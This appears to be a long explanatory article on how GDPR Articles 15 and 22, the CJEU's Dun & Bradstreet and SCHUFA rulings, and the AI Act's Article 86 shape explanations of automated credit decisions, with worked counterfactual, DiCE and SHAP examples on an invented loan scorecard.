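# Designing AI explanations to meet the GDPR: impact assessments and codesign with lawyers

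## The GDPR rules, explanation methods and impact assessments involved

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied in every member state since May 2018 and covers most organisations that handle information about identifiable people. A few of its rules cover decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. The people affected may ask how the software reached its result. Engineers in a research field called explainable AI have developed methods for describing what a complicated model did. It is still partly unsettled whether those methods meet the legal duty, and lawyers and engineers have begun to work on the question together.

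Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose personal data an organisation processes. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for compliance. Each member state has a supervisory authority, a public body that enforces the rules.

If someone applies for a €5,000 loan on a bank's website and the bank refuses it seconds later, before any employee has seen the application, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller. The applicant would rely largely on the provisions that the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract of €10 a month.

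### What the applicant may demand

Article 22 determines whether the bank could leave the decision to software at all. It gives data subjects a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble lists automatic refusal of an online credit application as one of its two examples, so the loan decision qualifies. If a bank employee had truly reviewed the file, the decision would not have been solely automated and Article 22 would not apply.

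There are three exceptions. A controller may automate such a decision when this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. A bank will normally rely on the contract or on consent. In either case it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention from the bank, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

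A bank that could have had a clerk decide will struggle to show that using software was "necessary", and EU legislators are now rewriting this passage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reads current law as a general ban with exceptions and objects that the Commission wants to abandon the ban. A compromise draft from May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" and kept the three safeguards. It would also let a controller rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision, which would remove the bank's difficulty. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*,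 and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February. The 2016 wording applies until the two agree on a new text.

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know how the bank reached it. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to inform her without being asked. Article 13 covers data she supplied herself, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Article 15 lets her request the information. Under all three articles, the bank must disclose that it uses automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for her. The GDPR does not define "meaningful" or "logic".

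The same words call for different information under Articles 13 and 15 because the two apply at different times. Information under Article 13 is due when the bank collects the data, before there is any decision, so it can only describe how the system treats applicants in general. An applicant can make a request under Article 15 after she is refused, when there is a particular result to explain. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data, which alone may be enough for her to spot a mistyped income or a debt that isn't hers. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, but a controller may not use this as a ground for withholding everything.

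Article 12 requires the answer to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" and in plain language. The bank has one month to reply, with a possible extension, and normally may not charge a fee. Article 12 is in tension with the provisions before it, because an explanation detailed enough to let someone challenge a credit score may be too long to be concise. Much of the work of designing explanations is managing this conflict.

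### The missing word "explanation"

The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but not in Article 22. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU regulation, in which the legislators give their reasons. Recital 71 lists the three safeguards in Article 22 and adds two more: specific information for the data subject and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

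The difference matters because only the articles bind. The refused applicant cannot win a case on Recital 71 alone. She has to base her claim on an article and use the recital as a guide to what that article means. Scholars have fought over whether this works. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to have an individual decision explained; Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that Articles 13 to 15 supply one. The UK's data protection regulator, in the ICO's *Legal framework*, sides with the second view and treats the right as implicit in Articles 15 and 22. (The ICO wrote this guidance when the UK still used the EU's wording. The UK now has its own rules on *Automated individual decision-making*, starting at Article 22A.)

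The best argument for an implied right to an explanation rests on the right to contest a decision in Article 22. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanations, starts from the premise that nobody can contest a decision without some understanding of it, so the right to contest would be empty if the controller could withhold its reasons. The study also notes that France and Hungary wrote a right to an explanation into national law while the debate was still unresolved. The Court of Justice has since supported such a right. According to its own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

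The dispute had practical consequences for designers. If the duty stopped at a general description, a bank could write one page and send it to everybody. A duty to explain the individual decision means the bank must be able to reconstruct each refusal, possibly months later, with the data and model version that produced it.

Two more articles apply more broadly than Article 22 because they cover decisions whether or not a human took part. Article 5 sets out the principles for all processing of personal data, including fairness, transparency and accountability. According to the ICO, a decision that comes with no explanation is unlikely to be fair, because it limits a person's ability to direct their own affairs, and unlikely to be transparent. Accountability means that the controller must be able to prove its compliance, and the ICO suggests giving people an explanation and documenting that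 this has been done. An explanation system therefore includes these records as well as a method and a screen.

Article 25, on data protection by design, requires the controller to build in safeguards both when it chooses its means of processing and while the processing runs. For the bank, choosing the means includes choosing a model, so its team needs to consider how to explain a model before picking it.

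### Models that are easy and hard to explain

Some models, which researchers call interpretable, need little added explanation. For example, a scorecard might award 40 points for a steady job, 30 for two years without a missed payment and 20 for savings, and approve anyone with at least 60. An applicant with only savings and a clean payment record would be refused with 50 points, and the bank could show her the sum. A decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of questions, is similar. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) uses a credit-scoring tree to illustrate that a lender can trace every step from income and credit history to the outcome.

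A bank might use a model, trained on past loans, that adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees. A missed payment may count heavily against a young applicant with high rent and hardly at all against an older one with savings. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations, and the model can treat each one differently. The bank's engineers can inspect every number in the model, but they can't read off a reason that a person could follow.

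For models like this, engineers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure adds afterwards. State and colleagues use model-agnostic procedures, which suit any model because they work only from pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas model-specific procedures use the inner structure of one type of model. The explanation might be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it raised or lowered the model's output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states how the applicant's data would have had to differ for the bank to approve the application.

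A post-hoc explanation, one added to a model after the fact, can be wrong about the model. This risk hardly arises when the bank simply shows its scorecard sum. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Douglas, a bioethicist at Monash University, thinks the risk of unfaithful explanations rules out post-hoc methods for fully automated decisions, because they only approximate the model, with no guarantee of accuracy, and so may mislead an applicant or win unearned trust. Douglas would use only interpretable models for these decisions, and would not automate predictions of human behaviour, such as loan default, at all.

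The warning is sound, but the conclusion seems too sweeping. Some post-hoc statements are easy to check. For example, if the bank tells the applicant that a monthly income €300 higher would have got her the loan, it can rerun the model with that income. Douglas also accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate, so lenders give up some performance when they choose a clearer model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has disputed this for years, particularly for tabular data like that in a loan file. If Rudin is right, a bank loses little by choosing a simple model, and Article 25 gives it a reason to try one first. But State and colleagues point out that even a formally interpretable model can be too complicated for a layperson, and a decision tree with two hundred branches would be.

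Engineers also distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from local ones, which explain a single decision. For a bank's credit model, "Income and payment history matter most in our scoring" is a global explanation, and "Your two missed payments in March and April decided the result" is a local one. The distinction fits the timing of the GDPR's rules fairly well, since the bank can give only a global explanation before a decision, while an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a local one.

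Older official guidance leaned towards global explanations. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national supervisory authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, suggested that controllers disclose the categories of data they use, why those data are relevant, how they build a profile and how they use it in a decision. State and colleagues quote its credit example, in which the lender must be able to explain the score and its rationale, and also tells the applicant that scoring supports responsible lending and that it tests its methods regularly. Most of that could go to every applicant unchanged, so it gives the woman refused €5,000 very little to argue with. Contestability, the degree to which a person can effectively challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, depends on the information specific to that person.

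### The data protection impact assessment

Before the bank switches such a system on, it has to assess the risks in writing. Article 35 requires this data protection impact assessment (DPIA) whenever processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects always requires one, and this includes automated lending. In the DPIA, the controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures against them. If a high risk remains that the controller cannot reduce, it must consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing. The ICO advises keeping the DPIA up to date and reviewing it whenever the processing changes. An explanation system can be included in the DPIA both as a measure against unfair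 refusals and as a source of risk if its explanations mislead.

### Involving lawyers and users

Under Article 35 the controller should also, where appropriate, seek the views of data subjects or their representatives. This gives controllers a lot of discretion, and explanation projects vary widely in how much influence they give outsiders.

The lightest way to involve lawyers is to ask their opinion of a finished product. For example, the bank shows a lawyer its refusal letter, and the lawyer objects that it does not disclose where the debt figure came from. State and colleagues presented legal experts with ready-made explanations of a credit decision and collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. This approach is quick and reveals defects that engineers miss. But if the bank's system never stored the source of the debt figure, rewording the letter will not fix the problem.

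Another approach is to draw requirements from lawyers, or from legal texts with their help, before building the system. For example, a lawyer reads Article 15 and concludes that the letter must name each item of data and its source. The engineers turn that into a database field and a test that fails when the field is empty. "Meaningful" is harder to turn into a field than "source", and a team can meet every requirement on its list and still send letters that nobody understands.

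Codesign goes further by letting lawyers, credit staff or refused applicants help shape the system before its design is settled. They can also redefine the problem it should solve. Applicants might care less about the weight of each factor than about correcting a wrong entry before the decision is made, which calls for a different interface and perhaps a different process. Codesign takes longer and costs more, and the organisation that runs it still decides what to adopt.

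The designers' choice of whom to invite also matters. A lawyer can judge whether an explanation contains what someone would need to contest a refusal, but can only guess whether an applicant would understand it. Article 12 requires the information to be intelligible to the data subject.

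## The Dun and Bradstreet judgment: what an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her finances as too weak. The check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells credit assessments to other companies. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, asked D&B how it had assessed her. D&B sent her a score that indicated very good credit, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

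So CK had a score that contradicted the refusal, and an explanation that would have been of little use to her even without the contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D&B rated people from 0 to 100 on age, address and length of residence, averaged the three ratings and advised against anyone below 75. A customer with 90, 90 and 30 would average 70 and be refused the contract. If she were told only that the three ratings counted equally, that would be true, but she wouldn't know that the 30 had caused the refusal or that a 45 instead would have been enough.

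CK complained to Austria's supervisory authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order before the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. In October 2019 the court ruled against D&B because it had neither explained the score nor properly justified withholding an explanation. The ruling became final, but D&B gave CK no further information. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought D&B had already done enough. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B should disclose. The court appointed an expert and, in February 2022, put a long list of questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

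### Why a credit agency owes an explanation

D&B had supplied only a number, and the phone company had turned CK down. Under Article 15, the duty to explain the logic applies to automated decisions, so a credit agency might argue that it doesn't make any.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and, in outline, how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

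If only the lender counted as deciding, the applicant could not demand the logic from the agency, and lenders seldom know how the agency calculates. The judges wanted to close this gap. The Court had paused CK's case until it had ruled on SCHUFA, and then asked the Vienna judges whether they still needed an answer. They did, because the SCHUFA ruling settled who must explain a score but not what the explanation must contain.

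It can be hard to show that anyone drew strongly on a score. In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, a man had asked a credit agency in 2021 for information about his data. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. The lower court found that such a company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if the score was too low, and considered this enough to require an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's judgment in June 2026 because nobody had established that the company had refused this man anything. Under its case law, the duty to explain arises only if an actual decision drew strongly on the score, and the possibility of harm is not enough.

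Judges at Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar position at a hearing about SCHUFA a week later, according to ad-hocnews. Their preliminary view was that calculating a score does not necessarily amount to an automated decision. They scheduled their ruling for 21 October 2026.

This reading fits the wording of Article 15 reasonably well, but it is hard on the people concerned. When a website denies a shopper payment by invoice, the shopper may notice only that the option is missing at checkout. Two years later, the shopper may have no evidence of a refusal, and the agency may never have known what its client did with the score. A seller could solve most of this at little cost by recording that it relied on a score and telling the customer at the time which agency supplied it.

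### The expert's list and the Court's answer

The expert in Vienna thought that D&B had to give CK at least the following:

- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value, for example an age band

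So that CK could verify all this, the expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. The list would help because a company can easily write a formula afterwards that produces one person's score, but it would struggle to invent one that also fits a year's worth of other people's scores.

The Court did not adopt this list. It began with the word "meaningful", which the official translations of the GDPR render differently. The information has to be useful in Dutch and Portuguese, relevant in Romanian, and significant in Spanish and Polish. The English and German words suggest both that people can understand it and that it is worth having. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so in practice an explanation should satisfy all of them. They treated "logic" similarly. The Czech and Polish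 versions use words for "procedure" and "principles", and the ruling includes both, so CK may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

The Court of Justice then held that D&B could not discharge its duty by sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The expert's second item is therefore not enough on its own. A controller can still add the formula for those who want it, and the objection hardly applies to a three-line scorecard. CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used, and D&B has to explain the calculation even if it is complicated.

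Paragraph 62 of the judgment has attracted designers' attention because it comes closest to describing an acceptable explanation. The Court wrote that the Vienna judges could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, D&B would tell the customer that she would have got the contract if that one factor had been rated 45.

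This is not a safe harbour, because the Court wrote that the Vienna judges "could" accept such a statement, and only for profiling of this kind. The passage also concerns clarity, while the paragraph before it sets out a separate duty to show which data went into the decision. A letter that told CK what rating would have sufficed, but not that her sex was a factor, would probably fail, and she might care more about the omitted fact.

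The Court neither required nor ruled out the expert's remaining items, the values and the intervals. They carry much the same information as paragraph 62 in a denser form. Anyone who knows that the next band starts at a rating of 45 can work out what would have changed the result. The expert's version lets a lawyer test many scenarios, whereas a single sentence about one change covers only the scenario that the company chose. The expert's list is clearly better for someone who plans to sue, but most people who only want to know why they can't have a phone contract would get more from the sentence.

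The Court dealt separately with the very good score. If D&B gave the phone company a different, worse profile and never showed it to CK, her right of access covers that profile too, because data that a controller generates about a person are still that person's data. D&B would also have to explain why the two results differed.

The Vienna judges had also asked whether the explanation must contain enough for CK to check that it is true. They reasoned that the right would otherwise be useless, since any controller could provide false information. The Court answered only part of this. CK can check whether her data are correct, because Article 15 separately gives her access to them. D&B must also explain the logic it "actually applied", so a false explanation breaks the law. But the Court did not give CK any particular means of finding out that an explanation is false. She was lucky, in a way,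 that the score D&B sent her contradicted the refusal, since a company with more consistent records would have sent a matching score and an equally empty explanation.

That leaves it largely to supervisory authorities and courts to check whether explanations are faithful. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority obtain all the information it needs from a controller, so, unlike the applicant, it can demand the model and the records and rerun the decision. How well the right works will therefore depend a good deal on whether authorities have the staff and the will to do this.

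### Trade secrets and other people's data

D&B's main defence was secrecy, and Austria's data protection act supported it by generally excluding access that would compromise a business or trade secret. German credit agencies had similar protection because the Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that SCHUFA need not reveal its formula and weights.

The Court of Justice held that if a controller believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Disclosure may be full or partial. Because the interests must be weighed case by case, a member state may not fix the outcome in advance, so EU law rules out the Austrian provision.

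The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, including the scores in the expert's list. CK has no automatic right to see how D&B rated thousands of strangers, but a court could examine the list or authorise D&B to release part of it. The Court of Justice also wants controllers, where possible, to communicate the data in a way that does not infringe anyone's rights. Removing the names would be an obvious way to do this.

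Under EU law, a trade secret must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be something its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The fact that a scoring company uses age and address would probably not meet this definition, but the precise weights might. Preparing a confidential file for the authority each time would be a heavy burden for a lender with thousands of requests a year. Writing explanations that contain no secrets would be less work, and paragraph 62 makes this easier because a statement about one changed input reveals little of the formula.

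A second ruling from the Verwaltungsgerichtshof narrows what applicants can obtain as their own data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that in June 2026 the judges held that the macroeconomic statistics a credit bureau feeds into its algorithm are not, on their own, personal data. A lower court had ordered the bureau to hand them over. But the Court of Justice described the "logic involved" as covering the use of personal data and other data, so a good explanation would still mention a regional statistic if it tipped the result.

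### The argument over whether the right exists

Computer scientists and lawyers had argued about the right to explanation for nearly a decade. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, when they wrote that the regulation would effectively create such a right. They pointed to the duty to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, and presented it to computer scientists as both a problem and an opportunity.

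Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, and their case was stronger than people sometimes remember. The European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation of the decision among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in Recital 71, which looks deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 can cover only the general workings of a system. Article 15 repeats their wording almost exactly, and its reference to "envisaged" consequences suggests that it is also forward-looking.

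Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that the test should be whether it helps that person use their rights. They also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the workings of a system from its individual decisions, because someone who understands how a deterministic model works and has their own data can derive the result. This second argument is convincing for a scorecard but weaker for a model made of several hundred trees, where any description short enough to understand leaves out the details needed to derive the result.

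The Court in effect accepted the first of Selbst and Powles's arguments. It held that the main purpose of Article 15's clause on logic is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. It concluded that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it no longer matters much that the recital is not binding.

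The judgment covers only automated decisions under Article 22. It doesn't specify which change in the data an explanation should mention when several would have reversed the result. The judges also didn't prescribe a level of detail or discuss the tension between keeping an explanation concise and including enough for a person to challenge the decision. National courts will have to resolve these questions.

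### What happened next in Austria

The case went back to Vienna's Administrative Court, which still had to decide what D&B must tell CK. If that court has since ruled, its decision has not been widely reported.

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers. It said that it now expected a high standard, that a generic description of scoring would probably not suffice, and that the information had to relate to the individual case. It added that companies invoking trade secrets should make the material available to the authority. It also warned that breaches could lead to fines and offered to discuss a code of conduct for credit scoring.

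In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from 2018, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes. A credit agency had answered an access request with three pages and denied making automated decisions. During the proceedings it emerged that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, indicating "very good creditworthiness", although it had earlier claimed to hold no specific scoring data. The agency also pleaded trade secrets, but it never specified which information was secret or submitted the material, despite the court's repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

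The complainant had waited almost six and a half years for that order. The case suggests that the secrecy procedure works against companies that make vague claims, but it is weaker evidence of how an agency with a precise, well-documented claim would fare. It also shows how important record-keeping is, since the complainant could hardly have contested scores the agency said it did not have.

### From the judgment to a list of requirements

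The two rulings imply the following requirements for a team building an explanation system. The checks in the last column are suggestions, because the judges did not prescribe any tests.

| Legal source | What the system must do | How one could check |
|---|---|---|
| C-203/22, paragraphs 58 and 66 | Explain the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to this person | Store the inputs, model version and result of every decision, then rerun a sample of refusals and compare the results |
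| C-203/22, paragraph 61 | Show which personal data went into the decision | Compare the data that the letter mentions with the stored inputs |
| C-203/22, paragraph 59 | Keep the explanation short and plain, without relying on a complex formula or a log of every step | Ask people with no background in credit to retell the reason in their own words |
| C-203/22, paragraph 62 (one acceptable option) | State how far different data would have changed the result | Enter the changed data into the same model version |
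| C-203/22, paragraphs 55 and 56 | Give reasons that a person can use to contest the decision | Ask an adviser to draft an objection from the letter alone |
| C-203/22, paragraphs 64 and 65 | Disclose the score behind the decision and explain any conflicting one | Compare the score that the person received with the one that the client received |
| C-203/22, paragraph 61 | Explain complex models as well as simple ones | Before launch, write explanations for the strangest refusals the team can find |
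| C-203/22, paragraphs 74 to 76 | Give the authority or court anything the controller wants to withhold as a secret or as other people's data | Rehearse one request and time how long the confidential file takes |
| C-634/21 | Have the credit agency explain its score where a client draws strongly on it | Send test requests to both the agency and the lender and see who answers |

Most of the rows depend on the first row. A lender that overwrites its model every month and keeps no old versions can't verify a statement about changed data or show an authority what it actually applied. But the stored records are personal data too, and the GDPR limits how long a controller may keep them. A sensible retention period would at least cover the time in which someone can still bring a claim.

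The fifth row is the hardest to pass. Checking that an explanation matches the model is an engineering task with a clear answer, but whether an adviser can draft an objection depends on the adviser, the case and whether there is anything to object to. Some refusals are correct, so the number of objections is the wrong measure of success.

### Proposed changes to Articles 15 and 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would affect both articles behind the judgment. It would amend Article 12 so that a controller could refuse an access request under Article 15, or charge for it, if the person abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

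A bank might try this argument against an applicant, claiming that they only want the loan. The bank should lose, because the Court has described contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right to learn the logic. People who use access requests in other disputes seem more vulnerable. In November, Turki (2026) reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* on a European Trade Union Institute study, according to which the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

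The Commission would replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. In February 2026 the member states began work on the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed that the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. By May, however, the compromise contained the wider contract exception, which would apply even where a human could have made the decision. If EDRi read the first draft correctly, part of the Commission's proposal had returned.

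The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White describes how it would affect the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Articles 15 or 22, so the May draft remains the best guide to what the member states want on those two articles. The package also affects the rules on impact assessments in Article 35.

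Three-way talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can start only when the Parliament has a position, which may come in February. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde expected two to three years of negotiations, which would mean a result in late 2027 at the earliest.

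A lender that designs its system to comply with the judgment now probably risks little. The ruling is based on the wording of Article 15 and on the right to contest a decision, and the May draft keeps that right. The wider contract exception would give lenders one less reason to keep people in the process, so they might automate more decisions and owe more explanations than they do today.

### The AI Act's separate right to explanation

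The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains its own right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

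Article 86 of the AI Act fills one gap in the GDPR, because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. If a bank employee considers an AI-generated score and then refuses a loan, the applicant is covered by Article 86 but not by Article 22 of the GDPR. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, here the bank, even if a credit agency calculated the score. A scorecard whose points people set by hand is probably not covered, because it would not count as AI under the Act.

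The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators amended them shortly before, and the rules for uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval in June, and the Council gave final approval at the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

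Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender can therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation until December 2027. That argument looks fairly strong, and few authorities are likely to test it in the meantime.

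Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR, while an applicant whose file an employee reviewed would rely on the AI Act. A bank that makes both kinds of decision can produce much of the explanation with the same software, but when an employee reviews the file, it also needs to record what the employee saw and whether the employee ever departed from the score.

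## Counterfactuals, feature attributions and rules: three ways to explain one loan refusal

The Court of Justice thought it might be clear enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed something similar in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Two of them had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, but all three argued that organisations should explain automated decisions anyway, approvals as well as refusals. In their example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

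They thought a person might want three things from an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change before applying again. None of these requires an explanation of the model's inner workings. A large neural network has millions of parameters, far more than the seven or so things people can hold in mind. A counterfactual only connects some facts about the applicant to the outcome.

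Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring only a general overview, and on that reading a counterfactual would have exceeded the legal minimum. Since the judgment, lenders have to meet a higher standard, so what a counterfactual leaves out matters more.

An invented lender makes it easier to compare the methods. It calculates

points = monthly income / 100 − debt / 500 + 2 × years in current job

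and approves anyone with at least 14 points. The applicant earns €1,800 a month, owes €6,000 and has been in her job for two years, so she has 18 − 12 + 4 = 10 points and the lender refuses. Nobody needs special software to explain a formula this short. But readers can check by hand whether each method gets it right, which they couldn't do with several hundred decision trees.

### Searching for the nearest approval

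The applicant is four points short. An income of €2,200, a debt of €4,000 or four years in the job would each have been enough on its own. So would an income of €2,000 combined with a debt of €5,000, and there are countless other combinations. Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to her actual situation by solving

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data and x′ is the hypothetical data to be found. The model's output for x′ is f(x′), and the desired output is y′, in this case 14. The squared term is the penalty for missing that target, and d(x, x′) is the penalty for differing from the real data. The number λ sets the balance between the two penalties. In practice, the engineer solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

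To make euros and years comparable, the distance d divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between an applicant and the median applicant, and adds up the results. Suppose the MAD is €600 for income, €2,000 for debt and two years for time in the job. Raising her income by €400 is then a distance of 0.67, while cutting her debt by €2,000 or adding two years in the job is a distance of 1, so the search picks income. With λ at 0.1, it stops at about €2,117, which would give her 13.2 points and another refusal. With λ at 10, it stops just under €2,200. The lender therefore has to round up and rerun the model before it sends anything.

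The explanation also depends on which population the lender uses to measure spread. If it used homeowners and got a MAD of €5,000 for debt, the debt cut would have a distance of only 0.4, and her letter would be about debt instead.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. Plain squared distances produced impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 when the data used only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. Absolute differences divided by the MAD worked better because they favour large changes to a few inputs over small changes to all of them, and this left the earlier grades unchanged.

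For the two black students in their results, however, the counterfactuals included being white. One student would have needed to be white and to have an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that omits race does not show that the predictions are independent of it, since the white students' counterfactuals came from the same network and did not mention race.

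### Offering several routes

An applicant who can't raise her income gets little from a letter about income. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of k counterfactuals at once. Their method, DiCE, solves

minimise over c₁ … cₖ: (1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

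The first part penalises counterfactuals that don't lead to approval, until they are safely past the threshold. The second part keeps them close to the applicant's real data. The last part rewards variety using det(K), the determinant of a table K whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). The determinant is zero if two counterfactuals are identical.

With the MADs above, the determinant is about 0.05 for a letter that gives the applicant two target incomes, €2,200 or €2,250, and about 0.59 for a letter that gives a target income of €2,200 or a target debt of €4,000. DiCE therefore ranks the second letter higher unless the lender sets λ₂ very low.

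DiCE also lets the user limit the changes it suggests. The applicant could rule out changes to her income, or allow her debt to fall by no more than €3,000. But the method changes each input independently, and Mothilal and colleagues warn that it could advise someone to get a higher degree and become younger. They suggest filtering out such cases afterwards.

The invented lender has a less absurd version of the problem. It would tell the applicant to stay in her job for two more years, but in that time she would probably get a raise and pay off some debt. If she earned €100 more and owed €500 less after one year, she would already have 19 − 11 + 6 = 14 points.

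Such advice also assumes that the lender won't change its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve an applicant who meets the stated condition within a certain period. She could then rely on the counterfactual, although the lender might reasonably want an exception if she had missed payments in the meantime.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

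The best-known feature attribution method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the attribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output for a person when only the inputs in S are known, and the right-hand bracket is how much that expected output changes when input i is also known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

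Suppose the lender's average applicant earns €2,400, owes €5,000 and has been in their job for four years, which gives a score of 22 points. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant would expect her to score 22. Learning her income lowers the expected score to 16, learning her debt lowers it to 14 and learning her time in the job lowers it to 10. The attributions are −6 for income, −2 for debt and −4 for time in the job.

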